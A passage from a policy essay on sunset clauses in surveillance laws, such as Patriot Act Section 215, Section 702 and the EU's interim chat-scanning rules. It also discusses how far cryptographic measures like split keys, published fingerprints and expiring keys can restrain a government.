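A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect telephone records, was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it repeatedly, and it lapsed in March 2020. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024 before letting it expire in June 2026.

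The EU has also repeatedly renewed its interim rules on scanning messages. It adopted the first version in 2021 for three years, then extended it to April 2026. In July 2026 it approved another temporary version, which lasts until April 2028, as Euronews reports in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Reuter notes that the Commission and the member governments now want to make the rules permanent.

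Sunset clauses are still worth having. They gave opponents of both American powers regular opportunities to bargain for reforms, including the end of bulk telephone records collection in 2015. They work badly when politicians fear blame for an attack after a lapse, because renewing is then the safe choice whatever the evidence. A stronger clause would forbid renewal until an independent body had published the system's error rates and results. The guidelines on contact-tracing apps that Afroogh and colleagues reviewed went further, calling for tests of effectiveness before widespread use. A clause should also specify who will delete the data and remove the sensors, since both remain after the law expires.

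### Whether cryptography can bind a government

Cryptography can stop an official from reading data without the key, but it can't stop a government from changing the system around it. The government might add entries to the list, order the company to issue new software, or pass a law that forces the holders of the key to cooperate. Early in 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple responded by no longer offering British users its strongest encryption for backups, though nobody had broken it.

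Dividing a key among five organisations gives little protection if all five have to obey the same government. Placing them in different countries would help, though few governments would let foreigners block a search during an emergency. Engineers can also publish a fingerprint of every version of the list and the software so that outsiders can notice any change, but this works only if people are free to object.

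Physical limits on surveillance are harder to change than software or laws. A software update can't make a radiation portal read messages, and a sewage sample from a whole city can't show who attended a meeting. A freedom tag has no such limits, so only its software and the law restrict how it is used.

Cryptography protects past recordings better than future ones. If a system encrypts each day's recordings with a new key and destroys the key after a week, a government that takes office a month after an election can't recover recordings made before the vote. But it would still inherit the cameras and could immediately start keeping new recordings.
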